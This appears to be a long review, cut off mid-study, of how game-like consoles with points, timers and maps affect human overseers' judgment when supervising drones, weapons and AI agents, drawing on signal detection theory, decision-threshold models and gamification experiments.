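# Game-like interfaces and the quality of human judgment in supervising automated systems

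## What game-like supervision interfaces are and how judgment is measured

People who supervise drones, weapons and, more recently, AI agents often work at consoles with features borrowed from video games. An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing code or using websites. At a typical console, a map fills the screen and shows twelve automated units moving about. Three icons are flashing because their units have stopped for approval. The overseer presses a key to jump to the first unit, reads a line of text describing its next step, and presses a second key to approve it. The view then jumps to the next unit. Handling all three requests may take ten seconds.

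Whether ten seconds was enough depends on what the three units were about to do and how much of it the overseer took in. The worry about such consoles is that they make overseers act faster but with less care. Care here means gathering and weighing enough evidence for the stakes before acting.

### The job and the console

The overseer's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the job using five roles set out by the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening to correct it, and learning from the outcome. Responding to the flashing icons involves monitoring and intervening.

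The effect of an inattentive overseer depends on the level of automation. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale on which, at step 5, the computer acts only once a person has approved, so a distracted overseer holds up the work. At step 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, so everything goes through while the overseer is distracted. A designer can move a system from step 5 to step 6 by adding a countdown to the approval button, after which the action goes ahead.

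One person can realistically watch twelve units, but that is far too many to control closely. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) put experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. With moderate automation, one operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and sensors of only three.

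A game-like interface is a console that looks or handles like a video game, with or without a score. The usual model is the real-time strategy game, in which one player directs many units on a map while time keeps running. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, remarked that the interfaces for some smart weapons already resembled popular video games, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (2011) assessed strategy games as a source of ideas for controlling several drones at once. Gamification is a broader idea. *Measuring the Reliability of a Gamified Stroop Task* (Wiley, 2024) quotes the standard definition, "the use of game design elements in nongame contexts", which covers points, levels and rankings.

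Game-like visuals and point scoring can be used separately. Salomon's *AgentCraft* (2026) shows coding agents as units on a map and borrows from games the quick cycling between units rather than a points table. Ukrainian combat units earn points for missions and spend them on equipment, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explains in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, and that scheme needs no game-like screen. An experiment on points therefore reveals little about maps, and vice versa.

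### Five working parts

Each part of a game-like console could improve or worsen judgment. A score can draw an overseer's attention to harmful actions if catching them earns points, or away from them if the points come from clearing the queue. A clock can keep an urgent case from waiting behind trivial ones, but it can also make the overseer stop looking for evidence before finding any. A map with icons can show at a glance which unit is in trouble, though overseers tend not to consider anything the designer left off it. Games let people practise rare emergencies safely, but a habit of acting quickly, learned where every mission restarts, may be wrong for real work. Feedback can teach an overseer which cases deserve a second look, but if it covers only speed, the overseer may learn not to take a second look at any.

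Some of these harms have precedents on consoles that were not games. Cummings recounts how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system, during the war in Iraq, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots. The displays were also confusing and the operators poorly trained, so the time limit was not solely to blame. In her other case, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, believing it was descending toward them when it was actually climbing. Their display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so they had to work it out from successive readings during a fight.

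An organisation can score supervisors' work without calling it a game. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight. A counter of approvals per hour rewards rapid acceptance whether or not it also awards badges.

### Telling good judgment from fast judgment

An overseer who rules on a proposed action can err by letting a harmful one through (a miss) or stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). These terms come from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on noisy evidence. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as this kind of task. Counting correct decisions fails as a measure of judgment because it ignores the difference between the two errors, as an invented example shows. An agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of them harmful, and two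 overseers review them all.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 4 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Harmful actions blocked (of 5) | 0 | 4 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms (of 95 harmless actions) | 0 | 9 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 95 | 90 |

Overseer A, who approved everything, was faster and had the higher overall accuracy but caught no errors. A's record illustrates the European Data Protection Supervisor's (2025) warning, in a *TechDispatch* briefing, that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

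Whether B is the better overseer depends on how bad each kind of error is. B stopped four more harmful actions than A but also made nine more needless stops, so B comes out ahead if missing one harmful action is more than 9/4, or 2.25, times as bad as one needless stop. B also took about 43 minutes longer, or close to 11 minutes for each additional harmful action caught. That extra time is well worth spending to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not to prevent a misplaced comma.

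There is a second thing that A's record hides: whether A could have told harmful from harmless by trying. OECS's *Signal detection theory*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates the problem with a memory test. Someone who looks at 25 faces studied earlier and answers "yes, seen it" to all of them scores 100%, and may remember every face or none. The remedy is to mix in new faces and keep two quantities apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two kinds of case as they appear to the observer. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer says yes. Under the theory's simplest assumptions,

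d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a harmful action caught and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. For Overseer B, with hits on 80% of harmful actions and false alarms on 9.5% of harmless ones, d′ comes to about 2.2. For Overseer A both rates are zero and the formula has no answer.

Percent correct can rank people wrongly. In an example from the same OECS entry, one person accepts 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct. Another accepts 98% of the old and 50% of the new, for 74% correct. Both have a d′ of 2, but the second person is more willing to say yes.

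The difference between sensitivity and criterion matters for consoles because the two problems need different fixes. A bad map could lower sensitivity by making harmful and harmless actions look alike, and urging the overseer to be careful will not solve that. A score that rewards throughput could leave sensitivity unchanged but shift the criterion, so that the overseer sees the warning signs and approves the action anyway. Misses increase in both cases. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that false alarms distinguish them, increasing when sensitivity falls and decreasing when the observer only demands stronger evidence. The two are very hard to tell apart when there were hardly any false alarms to begin with.

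Time to decide needs its own column because people can usually decide faster if they accept more errors. The last measure, calibration, is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If an overseer is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the decisions they make with 90% confidence will be correct. Calibration helps show when to call in a second reviewer, but it doesn't prevent harmful approvals by itself. If Overseer A had declared 95% confidence that each action was harmless, A would have been perfectly calibrated and still let the five harmful actions through.

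All of this requires knowing which five actions were harmful. On a live console, people may not find out for weeks, if ever. In laboratory studies, researchers avoid this problem by planting the harmful cases themselves, and a workplace can do something similar by mixing test items with known answers into the real queue.

### Two ways to become Overseer A

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched gauges and performed a tracking task with an automated aid. Of 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect directions from the aid, although they could have checked the evidence against them. Expertise reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues, whose results appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms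 along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events over a long watch. It can fail even when the overseer has no particular faith in the machine, because the overseer has stopped looking closely, or at all. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research back to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that watchers caught fewer targets after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

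That result is probably the best argument for a game-like console, since games provide a lot of feedback. The argument is limited, though, because a readout of approvals per minute is also feedback, and nothing in Mackworth's finding suggests that it would help anyone notice a harmful action.

### Faster, less accurate, less responsible

Three claims about game-like consoles are easy to confuse: that they make people faster, that they make them less accurate, and that they make them feel less responsible. Each needs its own evidence. Response times can settle the first, and counts of misses and false alarms on cases with known answers can settle the second. For the third, researchers mostly have to ask people how responsible they feel. Cummings's term "moral buffer" concerns this third claim and describes an interface that lets its user feel distant from the consequences of a decision.

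The three do not always change together. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which airline-style time pressure made pilots quicker but less accurate, because they did not use all the cues available to them. Critics of game-like consoles fear the same effect. But Wiley had 65 people name the ink colours of words, some with points and a display of their fastest time and some without, and in the first session those with points responded faster and made fewer errors. This shows that people can respond faster without becoming less accurate, but naming colours is very different from approving a drone's next move, so the result does not show that game-like consoles are free of the problem.

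A third pattern appears in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six, while for others a simulated AI greyed out unsafe options, leaving four, two or one. Participants with a single choice decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, and felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two, four or six choices did not differ significantly from one another in speed, accuracy or how responsible they felt.

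The gain in accuracy shows that the drone did better, but not necessarily that anyone's judgment did. In the nine rounds used to measure accuracy, the AI always left the correct action available, so participants with only one option could hardly choose badly unless they refused to choose. None of these three experiments compared a game-like console with a plain one on the same supervision task, so none directly tested whether a game-like interface affects judgment.

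Feeling responsible may still affect accuracy. Cummings cites a flight-simulation study in which people who had to justify their strategies and outcomes showed less automation bias and performed better overall. But being answerable to someone is different from feeling responsible, and a low score on a responsibility questionnaire cannot replace a count of misses.

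## How scores and clocks change the point at which people decide

An overseer reviewing a proposed action has to decide how likely harm must be to justify blocking it, and how much evidence to look at before deciding. A scoring system can distort the first decision if it penalizes errors by the wrong amounts, and it can lead overseers to stop looking at evidence too soon if it rewards speed. The size of these effects is easy to calculate for a hypothetical overseer who cares only about the score, but real people also care about other things.

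### When to block

Suppose that approving a harmful action causes a loss of 100 units and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 1. If the probability of harm is p, approving has an expected loss of 100p and blocking has an expected loss of 1 − p. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above the decision threshold of 1/101, or just under 1%. With this threshold, which is lower than most people would guess, the overseer should block even an action that is 98% likely to be harmless.

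Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic threshold model for this decision. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 100 and H = 1, the threshold is again 1/101.

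Suppose a console awards 1 point for approving a harmless action, deducts 5 for approving a harmful one, and gives nothing for a block. Approving an action with probability p of harm earns (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p points on average, which is positive when p is below 1/6. An overseer who maximizes points will therefore approve actions with up to a 16.7% chance of harm, about 17 times the proper threshold. Approving an action with a 10% chance of harm earns an average of 0.4 points, but its actual expected loss is 10, compared with 0.9 for blocking it.

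The calculation also works backwards. As *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* explains for heart patients, anyone who acts on a threshold of p treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. That is five false alarms for a threshold of 1/6 and a hundred for 1/101. Whoever set the penalty at 5 points made a judgment, perhaps without meaning to, about how bad harmful approvals are.

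So far the penalty has applied to every harmful approval. If only one in ten is detected and the rest count as cleared, a harmful approval earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. The expected score for approving becomes 1 − 0.6p, which is positive even when the action is certain to be harmful, so approving everything gives the highest expected score. Bringing the threshold back to 1/101 would require a penalty of 1,009 points, and there are better ways to score this work.

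Two overseers show how this affects a ranking. Overseer A approved everything, while Overseer B was slower and caught four of the five harmful actions but also blocked nine harmless ones.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost of errors | 500 | 109 |
| Time taken | 6.7 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Score if every miss comes to light | 70 | 81 |
| Points per minute | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Average score if one miss in ten comes to light | 97 | 86.4 |

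B wins narrowly if the console counts total points and someone finds every miss. A wins if the console ranks people by points per minute or if most misses go undetected.

### When to stop looking

The threshold calculation takes p as given, but the overseer has to estimate it from evidence, which takes time. Psychologists often represent quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. It treats the evidence as a running total that starts at zero and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. When the total reaches one of two evidence bounds, +a or −a, the person stops looking and gives the matching answer. Bounds closer to zero make decisions faster, but they also make noise more likely to carry the total to the wrong bound.

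Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the formulas:

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. They also prove that, under the model's assumptions, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average.

In this example, v and s both equal 1, each correct answer earns 1 point, and 2 units of time pass between one decision and the start of the next. The last two columns show points per unit of time, first with no penalty for errors and then with 5 points deducted for each error.

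| Evidence bound | Errors | Mean decision time | Points, errors free | Points, errors cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A person whose skill stays the same should decide faster under one rule than under the other. In the first two rows, where errors carry no penalty, lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by less than 3% but more than doubles the errors, so a manager who watched only the score would barely notice the change.

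The time between items also matters, and game-like consoles are good at reducing it. When errors carry no penalty, the best bound in this example gives 21% errors. If a hotkey cuts the gap between items from 2 units to 0.5, the best bound falls and gives 39% errors, because the next chance to score comes so soon that waiting to be more accurate on the current item is hardly worthwhile. A penalty of 5 points per error keeps errors much lower, but the shorter gap still raises them from about 2% to about 4%. The hotkey is convenient and harmless by itself, but it causes problems when combined with scoring by points per minute.

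Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) point out in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* that when the number of items is fixed and there is no time limit, people earn the most points by being extremely cautious. Over 100 items, the bound of 2 earns 98 points and the bound of 0.5 earns 73, even when errors lose no points. Hurrying earns more points when the shift has a fixed length and the overseer can get through as many items as time allows.

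The example also assumes that both answers are equally likely. In a queue where 95 of 100 actions are harmless, it makes sense to start the running total partway towards "approve". With v and s at 1, odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a head start of ln(19)/2, or about 1.5 units of evidence, so someone with bounds of 1 is past the approval bound before looking at anything. An overseer can end up like A by responding sensibly to a badly designed score, without particularly trusting the machine or losing attention.

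### Deadlines, draining points and combo multipliers

Under the strictest time limit, the overseer must answer at a fixed moment, T, and chooses whichever answer the evidence favours by then. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate here as Φ(−(v/s)√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If T is set to each of the mean decision times in the table above, errors rise from 27% to 32%, from 12% to 19%, and from 1.8% to 8%. The average time is the same in each pair, but the overseer can no longer settle an easy case quickly and use the time saved on a hard one.

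Most deadlines allow early answers, so an overseer can still deal with easy cases quickly but runs out of time on hard ones. To avoid that, the overseer can accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches or guess at the end. If time runs out on a veto-style console, the system's action goes ahead as if the overseer had approved it.

A score that falls while the overseer thinks applies gentler pressure than a deadline. It favours deciding on less evidence in every case, because looking longer always loses points, but it never cuts anyone off. The two kinds of clock can look identical in a log of response times. *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy* describes a task in which 16 people judged visual contrast. One fast condition had a one-second deadline, and in another the reward fell by 50 points a second. The researchers adjusted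 the deadlines and the rates of loss in pilot tests until the average response times matched.

A console could encourage care by locking for a few seconds after each error, so that each error also loses time. In the analysis by Bogacz and colleagues, the best bound depends on the sum of this lockout, the ordinary wait between items, and the time needed to see the item and press the key. A half-second wait between items with a 1.5-second lockout after errors therefore calls for the same bound as a two-second wait with no lockout.

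Many games use combo multipliers, which raise the value of each correct answer in an unbroken run and reset after a mistake. Suppose the first correct answer in a run earns 1 point, the second earns 2, and so on up to 5, with no other penalty for errors. Over a long session, the bounds of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the worked example then yield averages of 0.96, 1.26 and 1.21 points per unit of time. The best of the three is 1, compared with 0.5 under flat points, so this multiplier rewards more care.

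However, the multiplier ties that care to the length of the run rather than the danger of the action. An error loses the most points at the end of a long run and the fewest just after a reset, so an overseer playing for points has reason to examine an action closely in the first case and rush it in the second, even if the action is equally dangerous in both. The multiplier also depends on the console detecting mistakes. If the console scores nine in ten harmful approvals as correct, those approvals extend the run. And if the run counts quick clearances instead of correct ones, the overseer has more reason to hurry as the run gets longer.

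### Whether people follow the points

People often pursue points less single-mindedly than the models assume. *On the Difficulty of Overcoming One's Accuracy Bias* (Hübner, Druey and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 249 people on a flanker task, in which participants classify the middle letter of three and ignore the other two. A correct answer earned up to 500 points, losing one point for each millisecond after the first 150. Four groups faced different rules for errors. In the most extreme scheme, a wrong answer after 200 milliseconds earned 400 points and a correct one earned 450, so participants had little to gain by slowing down to avoid errors.

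Average behaviour hardly changed between the harshest scheme and the most extreme one, with mean error rates rising from 9.5% to 18.6% and mean response times falling from 443 to 412 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that in three of the four schemes, people would have earned more by answering very fast. They call the reluctance to do so an accuracy bias, and suggest that people were protecting their well-being, since making errors feels bad.

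The averages hide a large split among participants. Hübner and colleagues fitted a version of the diffusion model to 57 people in the extreme scheme and found only 14 who seriously pursued the money. These 14 averaged 64% accuracy at 304 milliseconds. The largest group, of 31, maintained 91% accuracy at 457 milliseconds and earned about a third fewer points. Fourteen out of 57 is still a large share for anyone running a control room. The incentive was also small, since the two groups' average earnings differed by less than €3, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the slower participants may not have understood the scheme.

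The 14 who got faster had lower bounds than the cautious group, but they also spent less time taking in the letters, so they were weighing poorer evidence. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model under the selective influence assumption* likewise indicates that speed pressure does not always affect the bound alone. Hurrying may therefore make overseers worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, as well as reducing how much evidence they require before deciding.

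Taylor and colleagues found the same caution without money at stake. They analysed data from three experiments in which 341 students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving when only a tenth of the dots moved together. Every group set higher bounds than would have maximised correct answers per unit of time, including a group told to ignore their errors. All the groups moved closer to the optimum with practice. They may have been learning the task, but Taylor and colleagues note that fatigue or boredom would also lower the bounds. An overseer late in a shift could likewise decide sooner because of practice, fatigue or boredom.

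Other experiments show people following payoffs more closely. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, rewarded people for spotting a familiar object in a cluttered scene. Detection fell when the object became rare, and larger rewards for detection restored it. They conclude that people maximise expected reward, once the analysis allows for how unevenly they perceive rewards. The review *Of monkeys and men* lists further studies in which people set bounds close to the most profitable level. It also lists evidence that some participants favour accuracy, at least while a task is new to them.

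These findings may be compatible. Koch and Perona paid people to catch more targets, which fits with the wish to avoid errors, while Hübner and colleagues paid people to make errors. It may be easier to pay people to be more careful than to be less careful. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, and people can also catch more targets by saying "yes" more readily, which produces more false alarms.

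Points can also make people try harder. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger rewards went with a higher drift rate and a lower bound, while larger penalties went with a higher bound. In the worked example, raising the drift rate v from 1 to 1.2 with the bound at 1 cuts errors from 12% to 8% and decision time from 0.76 to 0.69. Similarly, the 39 people in *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* moved their eyes sooner and fell for fewer distractors when they could win 50 pence. Extra effort could also explain why some experiments that add points to a task, such as Wiley's colour-naming test, find gains in both speed and accuracy. It is unclear whether anyone can keep up that effort for an eight-hour shift.

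### From split-second choices to long reviews

Nearly all of this evidence comes from choices that take about a second. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply the diffusion model to very fast binary decisions, though some have tried it on tasks lasting several seconds. The model's formulas are unsuitable for predicting how long a reviewer needs for an AI agent's code changes, because they assume that evidence arrives in a steady stream. In a ten-minute review, the evidence sits in files and logs that the reviewer may not open, and one line can settle the question.

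For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent of the evidence bound is how much material they open before deciding. In *Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs in Sample-Based Decisions*, Fiedler, McCaughey and colleagues (2021) studied a task closer to this situation, in which people chose how large a sample to look at, and that choice determined both speed and accuracy. They too found a strong bias toward accuracy, which, according to Hübner and colleagues, persisted even when people were given detailed feedback and hints.

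The same preference may not hold in a live review. Participants in the flanker task heard a tone after every error, whereas someone who approves a harmful action may not find out for weeks. If people are careful because errors feel bad, unnoticed errors should do much less to keep them careful. This is an inference, since none of these experiments hid most errors from participants.

The points for each outcome do not depend on how long a decision takes. Suppose a reviewer is about to approve an action, and there is a 2% chance that one more file would reveal it to be harmful. If a harmful approval does 100 units of harm, opening the file prevents 2 units on average, twice the harm of a needless block. On the console that deducts 5 points for every harmful approval, opening the file is worth an average of 0.1 points, while approving another action unread earns an average of 0.7 if 5% of actions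 are harmful. If only one harmful approval in ten is detected, blocking a harmful action scores an average of 0.4 points less than approving it. A reviewer trying to maximize points would then leave the file closed even if reading it took no time.

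## Laboratory experiments on points, themes and competition

In theory, people should hurry when a score rewards speed and take more care when it penalizes errors. Psychologists can test this by adding a game feature to a simple task and comparing the results with those from the plain version. Such tasks are very different from supervising drones or AI agents, but they let researchers separate the effect of a score from that of a theme or a rival, which is hard to do on a working console.

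### Points on a plain task

In *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2016) used a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most pictures but hold back on some. In the plain version, participants had 600 milliseconds to press the space bar when a green object appeared, and had to do nothing when a red one appeared. A quarter of the 300 pictures were red, and the task took about 11 minutes. The researchers analysed results from 287 people, 84 in a laboratory and 203 online. Each person did only one version.

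A second group did the same task for points. Each correct press earned

points = bonus × (600 − reaction time in milliseconds)/10.

The bonus multiplied the points for each press. It doubled every five trials and fell back to 1 when the person wrongly pressed for a red object. With a bonus of 1, a press at 400 milliseconds earned 20 points and a press at 350 earned 25. After 25 trials without a wrong press, the bonus reached 32 and the 400-millisecond press earned 640. Someone trying to score highly therefore had much more to lose from one wrong press than to gain from being slightly quicker.

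The points hardly affected behaviour. Reaction times were almost identical with and without them, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 6 to 1. The same test favoured no difference in wrong presses by about 4 to 1, but was inconclusive for failures to press in time when the object was green. People rated the version with points more highly than the plain one.

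Lumsden and colleagues suggest that their scoring was not punishing enough to have an effect. That is a little surprising given how much a long run was worth, but no one lost points already earned, and the points could not be exchanged for anything. Most people doing the plain version also got nearly everything right, which left little room for improvement. The result is reassuring about one score on one easy task, but it is little evidence of how a score would affect people who care about it.

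### Cowboys and civilians

The third group played a shoot-out game without points. Participants played sheriffs, and criminals had taken hostages in a saloon. Cartoon figures appeared in the saloon's doorway, and participants had to shoot the cowboys and spare the civilians.

This group was slower than the plain group, more often failed to shoot a cowboy in time, and shot many more civilians. The article's abstract reports a 28% rise in wrong shots, which almost certainly means 28 percentage points, or about 21 more civilians shot per person. The plain group made so few errors that a relative rise of 28% would be roughly one extra wrong shot in 75. Since the gap between the groups was more than three standard deviations, that reading would require people's scores to vary by only a fraction of a shot.

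Players of the shooting game were slower and made more errors of both kinds, which points to lower sensitivity. If the game had made them trigger-happy, they should have been faster and missed fewer cowboys.

Lumsden and colleagues acknowledge that the cowboys and civilians overlapped too much in colour and pose, which made them harder to tell apart than the red and green in the plain version. They also mention the busy background and a possible reluctance to shoot people, though reluctance could hardly explain why participants shot more civilians. The experiment changed both the story and the difficulty of the pictures, so it cannot isolate the story's effect.

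The confound may be the most useful part of the study for console designers. Participants rated the cartoon figures as no less intuitive than the red and green objects, even though they realized they were performing badly. Asking overseers whether icons are clear is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often they mistake one for another.

A theme does not always cause this problem. *No Pain, no Gain* (Bernecker and Ninaus, 2020) compared a plain memory test with a game version called "Brains vs. Zombies". In the plain version, a blue square appeared repeatedly in one of four places, and participants had to indicate where it had been two steps earlier. In the game, the square became a zombie on one of four gravestones. The researchers ran the comparison twice, with 190 people and then 183, and found no difference in accuracy either time. Players had to remember only the zombie's position,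 which was as easy to see as the square's.

Lumsden and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they discuss an alcohol-related training task whose theme surrounded the pictures without altering them. The study of that task found no evidence that the game version trained people less well. Adding a theme around the material people have to judge seems safer than changing the material itself.

Lumsden (2018), in *Is gamification a suitable tool for increasing participant engagement with cognitive tests?*, reports the same broad pattern across three online experiments. Points did not harm the data, but graphical themes reduced accuracy without clearly making the tests more enjoyable.

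### What the points pay for

Points had little effect in the go/no-go task, but there is some evidence that a different formula can change how people work. Sliwinska (2019), in *Exploring the Gamification Paradox*, a master's thesis, had 87 students look for a letter T among 10 or 20 letters, most or all of them Ls. Half the displays contained a T. After a practice round, each student did 600 trials, either plain or with a story, sounds, a high score to beat and points awarded by this formula:

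points = 2000 × P + (3000 − reaction time) + 100 × S

P is the share of the last ten answers that were correct, and S is the number of correct answers in a row. The formula rewards speed, but it rewards avoiding mistakes much more. Taking an extra half-second to look loses 500 points, while breaking a run of 20 takes about 2,000 points off the next correct answer and also lowers P.

Average speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but differences appeared when Sliwinska separated the displays by type. Students with the game features searched longer before deciding that there was no T, particularly in displays of 20 letters. They also missed fewer Ts and did not report noticeably more Ts where there were none.

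The students missed fewer Ts because they looked longer, not because they reported a T more readily. This is close to what a designer would want from an overseer, since missing a T resembles approving a harmful action. But the effects were small and only just reached statistical significance. They also depended on a three-way interaction between the presence of a T, the number of letters and the game features. Interactions like this often fail to replicate, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone designs a console based on it.

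The students with game features did not report being more motivated than the others. If the effect is real, the formula may have helped them by making clear which mistakes to avoid, without increasing their motivation.

Wiley's colour-naming test used the opposite kind of formula. Participants gained 5 points for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and won a 25-point bonus for beating their own fastest time, so one record offset the points deducted for five errors. The article's text reports gains in both speed and accuracy in the first session, but the averages in its table show a gain only in speed.

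| First session | Plain task | With points and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Word matches the ink colour | 678 ms, 96.0% correct | 638 ms, 94.6% correct |
| Word is unrelated to colour | 671 ms, 96.7% correct | 628 ms, 96.0% correct |
| Word names a different colour | 796 ms, 93.1% correct | 753 ms, 92.1% correct |

If the table is right, people with points answered about 40 milliseconds sooner but made about one more error per hundred answers, which would be an ordinary speed-accuracy trade-off in the direction the bonus encouraged. If the text is right, there was no trade-off. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that points can improve speed and accuracy together.

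When the same people returned three weeks later, neither difference was statistically significant. Wiley suggests that the bonus may have stopped motivating people once they were close to their physical limit and could no longer beat their records. A console that rewards personal bests could have the same problem, and would reward the riskiest decisions just before the rewards stopped motivating people.

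Sounds can also matter independently of points. Miranda and Palmer (2013), in *Intrinsic motivation and attentional capture from gamelike features*, ran three visual-search experiments and analysed data from 22, 31 and 22 students. In a training phase, students looked for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and reported the direction of a line inside it. In the first experiment, quick, correct answers earned points. For each student, one target colour usually brought a tenfold bonus with the crack of an electric whip, and the other usually brought a double bonus with a duller sound. The second experiment used only the points, and the third used only the sounds.

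The students then did a new search without points or bonus sounds, in which colour was irrelevant. After training with the sounds, with or without points, they were slower when the colour previously paired with the whip was present as a distraction. Training with points alone had no such effect. The sounds had apparently trained the students to attend to that colour, and they continued to do so after it stopped being useful.

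Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly across the three experiments, and Miranda and Palmer conclude that greater engagement did not improve performance. However, every training phase had either points or sounds, so there was no comparison with training that had neither. The study is better evidence about attention than about performance. It suggests that a satisfying sound for clearing one colour of alert might draw an overseer's attention to that colour when a different one needs it, though participants did not handle alerts.

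### More answers or better answers

Several of these experiments suggest that game features may have a more modest benefit, helping people keep responding. In the zombie study, participants playing the game were less likely to let the time run out without answering. The difference was not statistically significant in the first study but was in the second, which was designed as a repeat.

The scoring may explain part of the increase in answers. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost nothing, so guessing among the four gravestones scored better on average than not answering. Yet the additional answers did not lower accuracy, so they were probably not all blind guesses. The game also kept people's mood from declining during the task, and in the first study they found it less effortful.

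Wiley's data contain a similar hint. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed unusually slow responses, which may reflect brief lapses in attention. The plain group produced 61% of these in the first session and 67% three weeks later, although the two groups were similar in size. The effect on lapses may therefore have outlasted the effect on speed.

Fewer lapses would be valuable on a veto-style console, where silence counts as approval, but an overseer who responds to every request can still approve the wrong ones. Wiley also describes an experiment by Mekler and colleagues in which people wrote labels for images. Points increased the number of labels, and leaderboards or levels increased it further. A manager who judged the work only by the number of labels would see an improvement even if the labels were poor.

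One survey experiment measured the quantity and quality of responses separately. In *Real-time incentivizing survey completion with game-based rewards in experience sampling research* (2024), Dejonckheere, Verdonck and colleagues randomly assigned 193 people to a standard phone survey about their psychological states or to a version with rewards. According to m-Path's *Should you gamify your ESM / EMA study?* (ESM and EMA are names for surveys that prompt people repeatedly during daily life), participants received ten prompts a day for ten days. The game version gave people virtual coins and showed fireworks after each survey, with bonuses for streaks. They could spend the coins on fun facts or graphs of their own data.

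People who often spent their coins completed more surveys and opened them sooner. The rewards made no clear difference for the rest. The rewards may not have caused the difference between these groups, because participants chose whether to spend coins, and keen participants may have been more likely both to spend them and to answer promptly.

The finding about answer quality does compare the groups as the researchers assigned them. Some questions appeared twice in the same survey, and people in the game version answered them slightly less consistently. They took no less time to finish, so a supervisor looking only at completion times would not have noticed a problem. People earned coins for finishing a survey and nothing extra for consistent answers.

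*Gamification of mobile experience sampling improves data quality and quantity* reports the opposite result: people using the game version gave higher-quality answers. Participants described where they were, then played a game in which they rated the quality of such descriptions. Rating descriptions may have shown them what a good one looked like, or reminded them that someone would judge theirs. Quality was part of this game, whereas the coins in the other study depended only on completion. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it is untested because the two studies asked for different kinds of answer.

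### Racing a rival

Most of these tasks show all the evidence at once, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's work has to look for it and decide when to stop. Participants also had to gather evidence and decide when to stop in Tiokhin and Derex's (2019) *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, which examined whether scientists do careless work when they race to publish first.

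Each of the 260 participants saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was in the majority. Before guessing, they could open tiles one at a time, which took one second per tile in the basic version. They won 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

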